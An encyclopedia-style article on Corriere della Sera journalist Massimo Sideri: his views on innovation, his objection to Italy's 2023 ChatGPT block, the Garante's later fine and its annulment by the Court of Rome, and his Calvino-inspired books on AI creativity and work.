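# Massimo Sideri's Corriere della Sera columns on ChatGPT and generative AI

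## Massimo Sideri, his newspaper and the record of his columns

Massimo Sideri is an Italian journalist who writes about science, technology and innovation for the *Corriere della Sera*, a daily newspaper in Milan. Since late 2022 his subjects have included ChatGPT and other generative AI, software that produces new text, images or sound after training on large collections of examples. He has written about what these systems can do and what they mean for work and journalism. He also objected to the block on ChatGPT in Italy in spring 2023, which followed an order by the Garante, the country's data protection authority.

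ChatGPT is a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a generative AI system trained to predict the next piece of a text. Programmers do not write rules for such systems. *A chi serve l'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), by the Italian association Circoli Dossetti, gives the example of software that tells dogs from cats. The software starts from millions of pictures labelled by people, and a repeated procedure reduces the difference between its results and the expected ones. The association considers "statistically calibrated" a better description of this process than "learning".

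A language model learns from texts that nobody needs to label, because the right answer at each point is whatever comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary; after "The capital of Italy is", nearly all of the probability should fall on "Rome". During training, the penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a confident mistake gets a much larger penalty than a hesitant one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to reduce the average penalty. To write, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. OpenAI then trained its models further on sample conversations and people's ratings of their answers, which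 made them answer a question rather than merely continue it, as a raw model might. Later versions can also search the web. But the basic mechanism still rewards likely continuations, which can be false.

### Career

Sideri has been at the Corriere since 2000, according to The Future of Science's *Massimo Sideri*, an undated conference biography. His fields there include innovation, media, AI and computer crime. At the time, he had two weekly columns, one on labour and another, "Smart economy", on innovation, and he also wrote for the magazines *Sette*, *Io Donna* and *Style*. His early books include a 2007 title on how to save oneself from the permanent job, *Banda stretta* (2011, with Francesco Caio), a thriller with Simone Scelsa, and *Tecnologismi* (2013), whose subtitle refers to "dosage and precautions" for using social networks.

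By 2019 he was running *Corriere Innovazione*, the newspaper's monthly on innovation. He also directed the Galileo innovation festival in Padua and taught at the University of Trento, according to the introduction to ADESSO's *Intervista a Massimo Sideri* (2019). The most recent account of his posts, the book festival Taobuk's *Massimo Sideri*, describes him as professor of the history of innovation at Luiss University in Rome and as a correspondent and columnist for the Corriere, where he founded *Corriere Innovazione* and directed it for five years. That biography is undated but was online in December 2025, a year ago. It is good evidence that he had stopped directing the monthly by then, but weaker evidence of what he does now.

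### What he meant by innovation before ChatGPT

Two interviews from his years at *Corriere Innovazione* record his views before chatbots became a subject for general newspapers. In an undated interview with Morning Future, he said that equating innovation with technology is a misconception, and that it becomes a "misconception squared" when people also equate technology with computers. He said that fire is a technology too, and may have changed the world more than the internet has. His reasons for making this point were partly professional. He thought that readers become anxious when they see each new device as having no history, and that journalists should popularise innovation as the television presenter Piero Angela popularised science in Italy in the 1970s and 1980s. He also thought that few people care how a microchip works, but that they do care how the phone containing it will affect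 their lives.

Sideri declined to define innovation. Instead he offered a quip, which he attributed to the American technologist Nicholas Negroponte, that no citizen wants innovation from the state, no employee from the company and no family from its children. Sideri took this to mean that innovation is change, that people find the status quo reassuring, and that change has drawbacks as well as benefits. He went straight from this to the political conclusion that "innovation needs to be governed". He did not say who should govern it or how, so the remark should not be read as advance support for any particular intervention by an authority.

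When the interviewer asked how he balanced anxiety about innovation against optimism about the future, he called his position "a reasonably hopeful one". He rejected Rousseau's noble savage, the idea that people were better off before civilisation. He cited John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath*, which he summarised as the story of families who moved to the big cities after the Great Depression. (Steinbeck's migrants head for the farms of California, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Americans of the 1960s and 1970s were generally better off than the people in the novel, he argued, even though the transformation in between destroyed old jobs while creating new professions.

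This familiar defence of technological change has a well-known gap. Thirty years is most of a working life, and a comparison of the average American in 1935 and 1965 leaves out the worker who lost a trade in 1935 and never found another. Sideri's answer to this problem was education. He argued that those who tell the story of change should show people where to find information and how to take up the new opportunities, so that they are not left behind. That leaves much of the work of adjusting to the individual reader.

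He was not an enthusiast for the technology industry either. When Morning Future asked him about the famous names of Silicon Valley, he praised the intelligence of Jeff Bezos, whom he had interviewed, but said he was not fully persuaded by the myth of Amazon or of any of the other big entrepreneurs there. He recommended reading Keynes, Rousseau, Marx and Schumpeter, and, among living writers, Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who works on digital ethics. He told ADESSO that the obsession with technology was one of three things he disliked and, evidently still thinking of the medicine leaflet of 2013, added that technology was fine in the right doses.

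His book *La sindrome di Eustachio* ("Eustachio syndrome") applies these ideas to Italy. The title refers to Bartolomeo Eustachi, the sixteenth-century anatomist whom most people know only through the Eustachian tubes of the ear, and the syndrome is Italians' deafness to their own science. Sideri told ADESSO that the idea came from his own ignorance. He often reads the plaques on Italian buildings, and he kept finding inventions he had never heard of at school. His list includes spectacles from the end of the thirteenth century, Aldus Manutius's pocket-sized books in Venice, Bartolomeo Cristofori's piano, the microchip and the MP3. Very few of these inventions are computers, and he had made the same point to Morning Future about innovation in general.

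By Sideri's account, an Italian couple, the Bernacottis, invented the modern pencil, but French and German firms worked out how to manufacture it and built the well-known brands. He thought Italy still worked this way, with scientists and entrepreneurs in separate "silos", and he called this the country's biggest problem. He advised a young inventor not to be afraid of talking to people in business. He suspected that the silos reflected a cultural reserve towards science, and he pointed to public arguments about vaccines in which singers had as much say as doctors.

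The list needs some care as history, since Sideri was arguing for a cause. He told ADESSO that all of computing rests on the vacuum, whose existence Evangelista Torricelli demonstrated. That is true of the valves in the earliest electronic computers, but the transistors that replaced them need no vacuum. He also said that Antonio Meucci invented the telephone "without any shadow of doubt" and that the American Congress had recognised it. The House of Representatives passed a resolution in 2002 honouring Meucci's work on the telephone, but this fell well short of a ruling against Alexander Graham Bell. These corrections do not undermine the argument about silos, which depends much more on who turned inventions into companies than on who was first.

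Sideri continued the book's theme in *Geni invisibili* ("Invisible geniuses"), a podcast of 37 episodes. He returned to the Bernacottis and the piano, and added Federico Faggin, whom the series credits with the microprocessor. Listeners downloaded the first series more than 130,000 times.

Neither interview mentions language models, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, in February 2019, at first releasing only a reduced version. When ADESSO asked Sideri that September where Italian innovation excelled, he named robotics and biotechnology, then mentioned food, fashion and wine in passing. His general attitude to change therefore predates ChatGPT, but it cannot be taken as his opinion of it.

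### The Corriere and its coverage of AI

*Corriere della Sera*, where most of this work appeared, was founded in 1876 and has more readers than any other Italian daily. *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia* (Carrer and Chiusi, 2026) puts its circulation in March 2026 at 210,186 copies, print and digital combined. The newspaper is also in a serious internal dispute. On 5 December 2026, Cecconi (2026) reported in *Corriere della Sera e il caso Stefano Barigelli* that 87.5% of its journalists had rejected the appointment of Stefano Barigelli as editor. Their representatives called a strike and warned of a threat to editorial independence. The publisher, Urbano Cairo, rejected the accusations and defended the results of his ten years in charge.

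Carrer and Chiusi studied how Italian newspapers frame AI. In media research, a frame is the angle from which a text presents a subject, such as economic opportunity or threat. They collected 563 articles from four dailies in the spring and summer of 2024 and recorded each article's place in the paper, author, dominant frame and the companies it mentioned. The Corriere supplied 200 of the articles between 1 May and 3 July. Of those 200, 38% came from the economics pages, 24.5% from news and politics, and 21.5% from culture and entertainment. The companies mentioned most often were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia.

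The researchers found that the Corriere mostly presented AI as a neutral tool and an unstoppable revolution to which society should adapt. It presented benefits as real, with concrete examples that often came from Italian start-ups, and risks as possibilities, usually philosophical ones. The exceptions were deepfake fraud and copyright, which affects newspapers directly. Coverage of employment usually focused on workers' need for new skills and seldom on worries about mass unemployment. Cairo himself told readers that technology and progress "cannot be stopped".

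Some of this sounds like Sideri in his *Corriere Innovazione* years, especially the stress on training and adaptation, but the resemblance proves little about him. Carrer and Chiusi studied the newspaper as a whole and found contradictory positions within it. They classed only about one item in ten as an editorial or comment, which makes roughly twenty pieces by all writers over two months. They also left out the supplements and online-only articles, so their sample would capture only part of the work of a columnist who wrote for the magazines as well as the daily. Their period also begins a year after the block on ChatGPT. The study's counts are solid, but its complaint about missing harms is an interpretation, and it comes from the Hermes Center, a digital rights organisation with its own view of what newspapers should print.

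### The record since November 2022

Few of Sideri's columns on generative AI are openly available. Carrer and Chiusi report that the archives of all four newspapers they studied are open only to subscribers, which they see as limiting research by anyone without an institution to pay for access. They preferred the printed edition partly because an article's date and place in it stay fixed, while online articles can get new headlines, be updated or drop out of search engines.

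A full list of his Corriere columns by title and date would have to come from that archive. Without one, readers cannot tell how many columns he devoted to ChatGPT or when the first appeared. More importantly, it is hard to tell whether he changed his mind. A columnist who writes every week for four years about a technology that changes every few months has probably revised some of his views, so a single column or quotation shows only what he thought at the time.

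Because the archive is closed, readers may also mistake freely available Corriere articles by other writers for evidence of what Sideri thinks. Corriere della Sera's *Non dobbiamo avere paura dell'intelligenza (artificiale)* (2023), written by Daniele Manca and Gianmario Verona and published on 4 June, urges readers not to fear a challenge that humanity has set itself and to learn to master it. It could easily pass for the work of a "reasonably hopeful" innovation columnist. Gaggi (2023), in *The 2 Faces of Artificial Intelligence*, a translation of a Corriere article of 9 February, is cooler about OpenAI and observes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, has changed his relationship with ethics.

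Outside the newspaper's columns, his signed work from this period includes the following:

- **Issue 3 of 2023:** "E-mail volant, CO2 manet", an article in the magazine Civiltà delle Macchine (2023), with a title that adapts a Latin proverb to the carbon emissions of e-mail.
- **8 December 2023:** Prencipe and Sideri (2023), in *Il Visconte cibernetico*, on the novelist Italo Calvino and the dream of artificial intelligence.
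- **22 August 2025:** Prencipe and Sideri (2025), in *Il Cavaliere artificiale*, a second book that starts from Calvino, this time on the invisibility of new technologies.
- **Undated:** an episode of *Geni invisibili* that asks what would happen if Dante met ChatGPT.

These items differ in how much they show about Sideri's own views. The magazine article is about the environmental impact of digital life, a subject that Carrer and Chiusi found in only four of the Corriere's 200 items, but its title doesn't indicate a view on chatbots. The books deal with AI directly and at length, but Sideri wrote both with Andrea Prencipe, a management scholar who has served as rector of Luiss, so the arguments are not his alone. Luiss's *Presentazione del libro "Il Visconte Cibernetico"* lists only Prencipe as a speaker, so that talk about the first book doesn't help separate the two men's views. The podcast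 episode is Sideri's alone and has ChatGPT in its title, but it opens as a dramatic scene in which an offstage voice answers "You're telling me!" to a line from the *Paradiso* about the salty taste of other people's bread.

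## The 2023 block on ChatGPT in Italy and Sideri's objection

The case began on 20 March 2023, when a software fault showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other users' conversations in place of their own chat history. OpenAI confirmed the fault and said that other people might also have seen subscribers' names, e-mail addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. The Garante learned of this from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the decision in which it later fined OpenAI.

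The inquiry soon went well beyond the leak. The Garante enforces the GDPR, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires anyone who handles personal data to tell people what happens to it and to have a legal basis for using it, such as consent. The authority had four objections to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not adequately inform its users, or other people whose data it had collected. It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people. OpenAI meant the service for people over 13 but did not check users' ages, so children could receive unsuitable answers. None of these problems arose from the fault of 20 March, and all probably dated from the launch four months earlier.

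On 30 March the Garante's president signed urgent order no. 112, which provisionally barred OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy.

### The order and the closure

The order limited OpenAI's processing of data but did not tell it to close ChatGPT, as the jurist Vitalba Azzollini stressed on 5 April 2023 in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, a reply to critics who saw the Garante as an obstacle to progress. She explained that limiting processing means singling out certain data and making them unavailable for further use. OpenAI could in principle have kept the service running without those data, but it shut out users in Italy instead. A contributor to the local news site VareseNews (2023) had used ChatGPT for work in the morning and found it switched off that evening. OpenAI was refunding paying customers.

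Many accounts merge the two steps. *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of software developers, attributes the ChatGPT ban to "the Italian government", though the data protection authority, the Garante, issued the order. The Garante contributed to the confusion. Its public note opened with "Stop a ChatGPT", according to L'Indipendente's *Il Garante della Privacy dispone il blocco immediato di ChatGPT in Italia* (2023).

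In practice, the distinction is narrower than Azzollini suggested. ChatGPT cannot answer people in Italy without processing what they type, so closing the service there was the obvious way to comply quickly. But the closure did nothing for Italians whose data OpenAI had already collected from the web, and the same model remained available in other countries.

Azzollini also concluded that if OpenAI could not separate the data of people in Italy from the rest, it presumably could not isolate the data of one person who asked for a correction or deletion, which the GDPR gives everyone the right to request. She inferred this from the company's behaviour, and OpenAI may simply have chosen the quickest option. However, its later answer on corrections partly supports her conclusion.

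### The April conditions

On 11 April the Garante set nine conditions for ChatGPT's return. In a press release the next day, Garante privacy's *ChatGPT*, it gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet the main ones. If OpenAI did so, the grounds for urgency would lapse and the service could return. Two of the nine conditions had later deadlines. The table groups the conditions and lists the replies that Garante privacy records.

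| Condition | Deadline | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the use of data in training, in a notice that people can read before they register | 30 April | New privacy policy, with links on the home, log-in and registration pages |
| Stop relying on the user's contract as the legal basis for training; choose consent or "legitimate interest" | 30 April | Legitimate interest |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data in training | 30 April | Online forms for objections and opt-outs |
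| Correct false personal data, or delete the data if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Deletion form; research on correction continuing |
| Ask for users' ages and exclude minors | 30 April | Under-13s excluded; those aged 13 to 17 admitted if they declare a parent's consent |
| Submit a plan for real age verification | 31 May, for use by 30 September | Checks by an outside company, Yoti |
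| Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet | 15 May | Newspaper interview and notices, a web page and a planned video |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT came back the same day after a four-week block. According to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*, the company had promised to make its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find, and to add a new form for people across the EU. The Garante evidently accepted less on age than it had asked for, since its condition would have kept out everyone under 18.

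The information campaign went worse. The April order required OpenAI to agree the campaign with the Garante beforehand, but OpenAI published an interview with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, in *La Repubblica* and bought space in two newspapers without doing so. The Garante objected strongly on 18 May. In June it judged a revised plan unlikely to reach enough people and refused to lend its logo.

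### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante began penalty proceedings on 26 January 2024. On 2 November it adopted decision no. 755, which fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The Garante found that OpenAI failed to report the March 2023 leak to it, identified no legal basis before it began training, gave people inadequate information, lacked age checks and did not carry out the earlier campaign. These findings did not include the complaint about false information. The Garante had sent the Irish data protection authority its papers on infringements it considered ongoing, which may have included that complaint.

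On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the whole decision. The ruling depended on which country's authority had the power to decide (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, when a company has an establishment in the EU and handles data across borders, the authority in the country of that establishment takes the lead. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT launched, so each national authority could act on its own territory. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante began its penalty proceedings, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's subsidiary in Ireland.

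The GDPR does not specify what happens to a case already under way. The court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. The Garante replied that this applied only to continuing infringements, and that the ones it had punished were completed before February 2024. The opinion does describe its subject as "mainly" continuing infringements, but the court answered that "mainly" does not mean "only", and that an authority's power to act cannot depend on first settling what kind of infringement took place. The court therefore did not examine OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, including those about whether the company had broken the law.

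In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Christakis and Monga (2026) find the reasoning on competence unpersuasive and see a gap in enforcement for the launch period. Their worry is understandable, since a company under investigation can now change its regulator by having an office recognised before the decision is issued. But OpenAI set up its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, before the Garante's first order, so the facts do not show that it did so to escape this case.

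Garante privacy has temporarily removed the text of its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), according to a notice on the document's web page. The law firm ADVANT Nctm writes in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) that it expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged infringements. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed.

The judgment does not show that those who opposed the 2023 block were right. OpenAI challenged only the 2024 decision, and the court said the January 2024 proceedings had begun legitimately. In March 2023, there was no lead authority the Garante could have passed the case to.

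### Sideri's shutter

An April 2023 article on the Finocchiaro law firm's website quotes Sideri as saying that one cannot "chiudere la saracinesca" on innovation, or pull down the shutter, as Italian shopkeepers do at closing time. This phrase is the only part of his argument found in open sources, and it is quoted second-hand, so any fuller version is a reconstruction.

The shutter image fits the closure better than the order, and strictly speaking OpenAI closed the service. Sideri had said before that innovation needs to be governed, so he probably did not mean that authorities should leave ChatGPT alone. He may have meant that they should set conditions while the service stayed open.

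Razzante (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale, dal Garante un altolà opportuno*, wrote on 3 April that people were asking whether anyone can block AI and whether it is right to limit innovation. Sideri's "cannot" could be an answer to either question. He may have thought that a block would fail, or that it would be wrong even if it succeeded, and these claims need different evidence.

### Whether the block worked

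People in Italy could get around the block by using a virtual private network (VPN) to route their connection through another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data from other EU countries to predict how often Italians would have searched Google for VPNs without the block. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after it began, searches were 52 percentage points above the prediction. Over the working week, they averaged about 21 points above it. This was a large jump in interest, but Google measures searches on a relative scale, so the figures are not percentages of the Italian population.

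The economists also had no daily figures for VPN use, and some people who searched for a VPN may not have connected to one. They had figures for Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians using Tor's "bridges", entry points that are harder to block, rose by a little under 10%, while use of the ordinary entry points barely changed. So some people got round the closure, but nobody knows how many.

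If Sideri meant that a block could not keep determined Italians away from ChatGPT, he was right. But the Garante's aim was to make OpenAI comply with the GDPR, and the order was much more effective at that. Within four weeks the company had published an explanation of its training, given people a way to object and introduced an age question. Some of these changes reached users well beyond Italy. Cross-Border Data Forum's March 2026 commentary, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, argues that OpenAI made them because a regulator forced it to, and the timing of the April changes is good evidence for this. The commentary also argues that AI companies would not have made any of their wider changes voluntarily, such as opening European offices, which is harder to establish.

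After the changes, a child could still type a false date of birth. OpenAI had no working method of correcting what a model produced about a person, and it did not retrain its models without Italians' data.

Still, the order compares well with gentler methods. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany opened investigations in spring 2023 without blocking ChatGPT. By March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, none of them had published a final decision on the launch period. The Garante's own €15 million fine has now been overturned too. The four-week limitation achieved more than the fine did, which weakens the argument that blocks are futile.

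### What the closure cost

The objection that the block was wrong even if it worked depends partly on how much harm the block did. The best evidence comes from programmers, whose work is recorded publicly on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. Kreitmeir and Raschky followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They compared Monday to Thursday of the week before the block with the same days the week after, which kept the Easter holiday out of the data.

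Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (others after − others before)

The result is the effect of the closure if nothing else made Italy's change differ from its neighbours'. The economists also adjusted for each user's usual level of activity, for the day and for existing trends. As a check, they ran the same comparison on earlier weeks with no closure and found no similar pattern.

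Overall, they found no significant effect on output. On an average day about 23% of users recorded some productive activity, and this share rose by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8. But the share of users who closed an "issue", meaning a reported bug or task, fell by 0.45 points against an average of 1.4%, or by nearly a third.

The surprising result was among less experienced programmers, defined as those with accounts created in 2017 or later. Their output rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 23%, and project owners accepted a larger share of their proposed changes. The increase in the share accepted remains statistically significant after correcting for testing many outcomes. After the same correction, the increase in output is not significant at the usual 5% level on any of the three measures.

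Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that losing ChatGPT helped beginners because they had trouble spotting its mistakes. They cite an analysis of its answers to 517 programming questions, in which 52% contained errors and users overlooked those errors 39% of the time. They also allow that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction, and their data cannot separate the two explanations.

An earlier version of the study, published in April 2023 as *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, gives a very different impression. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported that the output of Italian developers, measured by software releases, fell by around 50% for two working days. That figure is still easy to find and would support Sideri's argument, but releases are rare. The chance that a developer published one on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and only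 among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Broader measures of activity showed no significant change. The sample, just over 8,000 users, was also much smaller than in the 2024 version, which has replaced this paper.

So the study gives little support to the idea that the closure did serious damage, at least to programmers in its first week, but it doesn't show that the closure was harmless. Programmers are unusually good at getting round a block, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also used OpenAI's technology, kept working. The data leave out teachers, translators and people like the VareseNews contributor, who had been using ChatGPT that morning to write a test on young people's language. They also date from early 2023, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, and a four-week closure today would probably do far more damage.

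### Existing law and proportionality

Sideri might have objected to the block on principle, regardless of its consequences. The most common reply in Italy was that the Garante had no choice. Azzollini wrote that applying the law "is not an option" for an administrative authority, which must protect people's rights before it can begin the cooperative dialogue that many critics wanted. Il Foglio (2023) similarly described the order as a reminder to the public that regulation of AI already existed. An article in the University of Verona's Univrmagazine rejected the cliché that Italy is hostile to innovation and called it more puzzling that other EU countries had not yet followed Italy.

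This reply shows that the Garante had to act, but not that it had to block ChatGPT. The GDPR gives authorities a range of powers, from a warning to a ban on processing, and requires them to choose measures that are appropriate, necessary and proportionate. One of these powers is to order a company to comply by a set date. The Garante used it on 11 April and could have started with it.

The best argument for Sideri's objection is that the Garante imposed its limitation on 30 March but sent OpenAI a request for information, including how ChatGPT worked, on 4 April. The leak gave it a reason to hurry, but the faults it listed were months old, and OpenAI might have fixed several of them under a short deadline without cutting off users. In the Garante's defence, OpenAI had launched a product for the general public without meeting basic requirements, children were using it unchecked, and the measure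 was temporary. A deadline alone also might not have made the company act so fast. On balance, the Garante was right to intervene and probably right to threaten a limitation, but it should have asked its questions first.

Some critics had a more basic complaint, that the GDPR is poorly suited to this technology. The accuracy rule is the clearest example. Engineers can't correct a false statement in a language model the way a newspaper corrects its archive, because the model has no separate entry for each person. The Garante partly conceded this when it allowed deletion where correction was technically impossible. On 2 April Stefano Zacchiroli asked on an Italian mailing list why ChatGPT's falsehoods about people were the Garante's business, since someone who published the same falsehoods on a website would at most face a defamation suit. Borghi (2023), of the University of Turin, replied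 that they become its business when producing them requires the data of millions of unwitting citizens.

Borghi's answer justifies the authority's interest in how OpenAI trained its models, but it does not make the errors easier to correct. Azzollini held this difficulty against OpenAI, arguing that a company that cannot respect people's rights is breaking the law that grants them. The critics saw it as a reason for restraint until there was a better law. In April 2023 that would have meant a long wait, since the EU's regulation on AI was still a proposal and, as Il Foglio reported, its negotiators disagreed over how strictly to treat chatbots.

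## Sideri on machine creativity, work and journalism

*Il Visconte cibernetico*, the book Sideri published with Andrea Prencipe in December 2023, takes its title from two works by Italo Calvino. In *Il visconte dimezzato* (*The Cloven Viscount*, 1952), a cannonball splits a nobleman into a wicked half and a virtuous half. Both make life difficult for their neighbours until a doctor sews them back together. "Cibernetico" probably refers to "Cibernetica e fantasmi" ("Cybernetics and Ghosts"), a 1967 lecture in which Calvino asked whether a machine could write literature.

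### Calvino's writing machine

Calvino wrote the text for the Associazione Culturale Italiana, a lecture society, in November 1967, when cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, was fashionable. He began with a tribe's first storyteller, who tries out combinations of a few characters and actions. This picture had some support from scholars. The Russian folklorist Vladimir Propp had reduced his country's fairy tales to 31 basic events in a roughly fixed order, and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss had analysed myths as rearrangements of a limited set of terms.

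One of Calvino's examples was a book of 1961 by the French writer Raymond Queneau, which contains ten sonnets of fourteen lines each. Queneau cut the pages into strips, so that a reader can combine any of the ten first lines with any of the ten second lines, and so on. The number of possible poems is

10 × 10 × … × 10 (fourteen times) = 10¹⁴

or a hundred thousand billion. Reading one a minute without sleep would take about 190 million years.

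Calvino said in his lecture that a machine able to replace the poet in this way would be too complicated to be worth building, and that he was interested in the theoretical possibility. *Le tecnologie dell'informazione nella scrittura di Italo Calvino e Paolo Volponi* (Lima, 2020) describes him as hoping for a machine that could produce literature, but the lecture is more detached. If a machine could write, he suggested, then perhaps writers were already machines, putting one word after another by following rules that they often cannot state but that someone could extract from examples. He was thinking of how writers learn from other writers, but this also fairly describes how engineers train a language model.

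He also guessed that the machine would begin as a classicist, good at regular verse and at novels that obey all the rules. A true literary machine, he thought, would grow tired of its own order and produce disorder in response.

Calvino introduced the ghosts later, drawing on Freud's work on jokes. He argued that a chance combination of words can suddenly release a meaning that people have kept out of their conscious minds. A machine can run through every permutation, but the poetic effect occurs only when one of them strikes a person who has an unconscious and lives in a particular society. On his account, a machine could produce a great poem, but the text would become one only when somebody read it.

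Generative AI complicates this division of labour. With Queneau's strips, every combination counts as equally good. A 100-token text drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms, almost all of them gibberish. A language model avoids most of the gibberish because its probabilities come from people's writing and ratings. Some of Calvino's ghosts are therefore already in the machine, at least as traces of what earlier writers and readers preferred. This weakens the idea that the machine combines words blindly until a human notices something good, though it doesn't give the machine an unconscious.

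### What Prencipe and Sideri take from Calvino

According to the publisher's description, Prencipe and Sideri's book presents a "Calvino method", a way of understanding complicated things through pairs of opposites such as lightness and weight, or precision and vagueness. Prencipe and Sideri apply it to an age of widespread prosperity and terrible inequality, and of rapid change and human resistance to it. They ask whether AI will enrich humanity or threaten its existence, and whether it makes knowledge easier to reach or makes it trivial. They answer that these opposites coexist, and that people must know both sides to handle their own future "with seriousness and lightness".

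This is sales copy, so it is weak evidence of what Sideri believes. It does show that in late 2023 he put his name to a book that took existential risk seriously as well as the benefits.

The method works better for the second pair than for the first. Knowledge can become both easier and more trivial, since the same chatbot can help one student understand a book and let another avoid reading it. But if AI made everyone richer for twenty years and then killed them, nobody would call the result a balance. The important questions are how likely extinction is and what could prevent it, and pairing extinction with enrichment doesn't help answer them. The book may address this, but the description doesn't suggest that it does.

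Calvino's appeal to Sideri is easy to understand. Lima describes Calvino's attitude to new technology as pragmatic and reformist, and says he thought nostalgic gloom wasted the chance to act. In 1967 Calvino defended space exploration in the *Corriere della Sera*, where the novelist Anna Maria Ortese had complained that it was taking away the Moon's poetry. He cited Galileo and argued that science could feed the literary imagination. Sideri made a similar case to readers worried about innovation, though he usually drew on the history of inventions.

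The newspaper has since tried something close to Calvino's machine. On 10 August 2025 its Sunday supplement, *La Lettura*, printed four imitations of his *Invisible Cities*, produced by Claude, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT. The book consists of short descriptions of imaginary cities, most with women's names. Barenghi (2025), in *Calvino apocrifo e la IA*, lists the new cities as Selenia, Eufemia, Riflessia and Anèlia. Calvino had already used the name Eufemia for a city where travellers trade memories. So one system, apparently Gemini, reused an existing name, although its text may still have been original.

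The experiment is a good test of the classicist machine, because *Invisible Cities* has a strict form and a very recognisable style. It is a much weaker test of whether a system can break with a form for good reasons. Four short texts from August 2025 are also weak evidence about the systems of December 2026.

Other *Corriere* writers have made more definite claims about the limits of AI, and these claims have dated quickly. In *Corriere* on 4 June 2023, Manca and Verona recalled that they had seen ChatGPT as a large rear-view mirror, tied to the past because it learned from information that people had already produced. By then, six months after ChatGPT's launch, they were calling the new AI creative. Calvino's lecture explains why their earlier view was wrong. A poem or a mathematical proof can be new even if every word or step in it is old.

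According to Carrer and Chiusi, Aldo Grasso, the newspaper's television critic, was arguing a year later that AI is incapable of irreverence. Chatbots' lack of irreverence could easily be a commercial decision, since companies train them to be polite. Sideri makes none of these claims.

### Jobs

Calvino is less helpful on employment. Lima contrasts him with Paolo Volponi, a novelist who was also an executive at Olivetti, the Italian maker of typewriters and computers. Calvino was more interested in using computing to find new ways of composing a text than in its social effects. Volponi wrote about how machines affected the people who worked with them, sometimes freeing them from repetitive and degrading labour but more often imposing the logic of profit and leaving them alienated. Anyone who approaches AI through Calvino is therefore likely to ask whether a machine can write stories before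 asking who will still earn a living from writing them.

Sideri's known argument about jobs, that change creates new professions as it destroys old ones, predates ChatGPT. Any predictions he has since made about generative AI's effect on particular occupations are probably in the *Corriere*'s closed archive. The coverage around him can be examined, however, and Carrer and Chiusi describe it in detail for May and June 2024.

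In that coverage James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, said that AI would "probably" create more jobs than it destroyed. The head of Amazon's cloud business, the governor of the Bank of Italy and the leader of the Five Star Movement took much the same view. The entrepreneur Sergio Dompé spoke of 300,000 new jobs and €80 billion of extra output. An article on a survey by a research foundation for labour consultants called AI a challenge to the world of work, but it was referring to training rather than employment. Across the four newspapers in the study, 141 of the 563 articles mentioned effects on work.

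Carrer and Chiusi object that most of those who spoke were executives, consultants and founders, and that the people harmed by AI were absent. This is a strong criticism of the coverage, and it would apply to any columnist who relied on the same sources. Dompé's figures are an entrepreneur's forecast and need at least as much checking as a trade union's warning.

The best argument for calm appeared in *Il Sole 24 Ore*, the business daily. Donato Ferri, a manager at the consultancy EY, said there was no evidence of mass technological unemployment, and that automation could partly make up for a fall of 5.6 million in Italy's active population by 2033. These two points are compatible, though Carrer and Chiusi present the second as if it undercut the first. In a country short of workers, a machine can take over tasks without taking anybody's job. The weakness of the argument is that the shortages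 and the automation may affect different occupations, and a shortage of nurses does little for a translator whose work is automated.

The study presents its 2026 evidence as clearer than it is. It criticises the *Corriere* for treating the replacement of workers as hypothetical at a time when, it says, replacement is real and growing, but it gives no figures. The same chapter cites a *Fortune* article about thousands of chief executives who saw no effect of AI on productivity or employment. Both could be true, since a few occupations can shrink while total employment hardly changes. Executives can also report only what has happened so far, and their firms have often barely started to use the systems. On this evidence, the newspaper was right not to announce mass unemployment in 2024, but it should have looked more closely at the occupations most at risk.

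The study criticises the *Corriere* for discussing hypothetical risks, such as human extinction and superintelligent machines, while neglecting harms from systems already in use, such as those that governments use at borders. This is partly a disagreement about which dangers matter most. A journalist who thinks that humans could seriously lose control of AI has good reason to write about it before it happens, but the study would count that article as speculation. It would probably make the same criticism of Prencipe and Sideri's book, whose central question has existential risk on one side.

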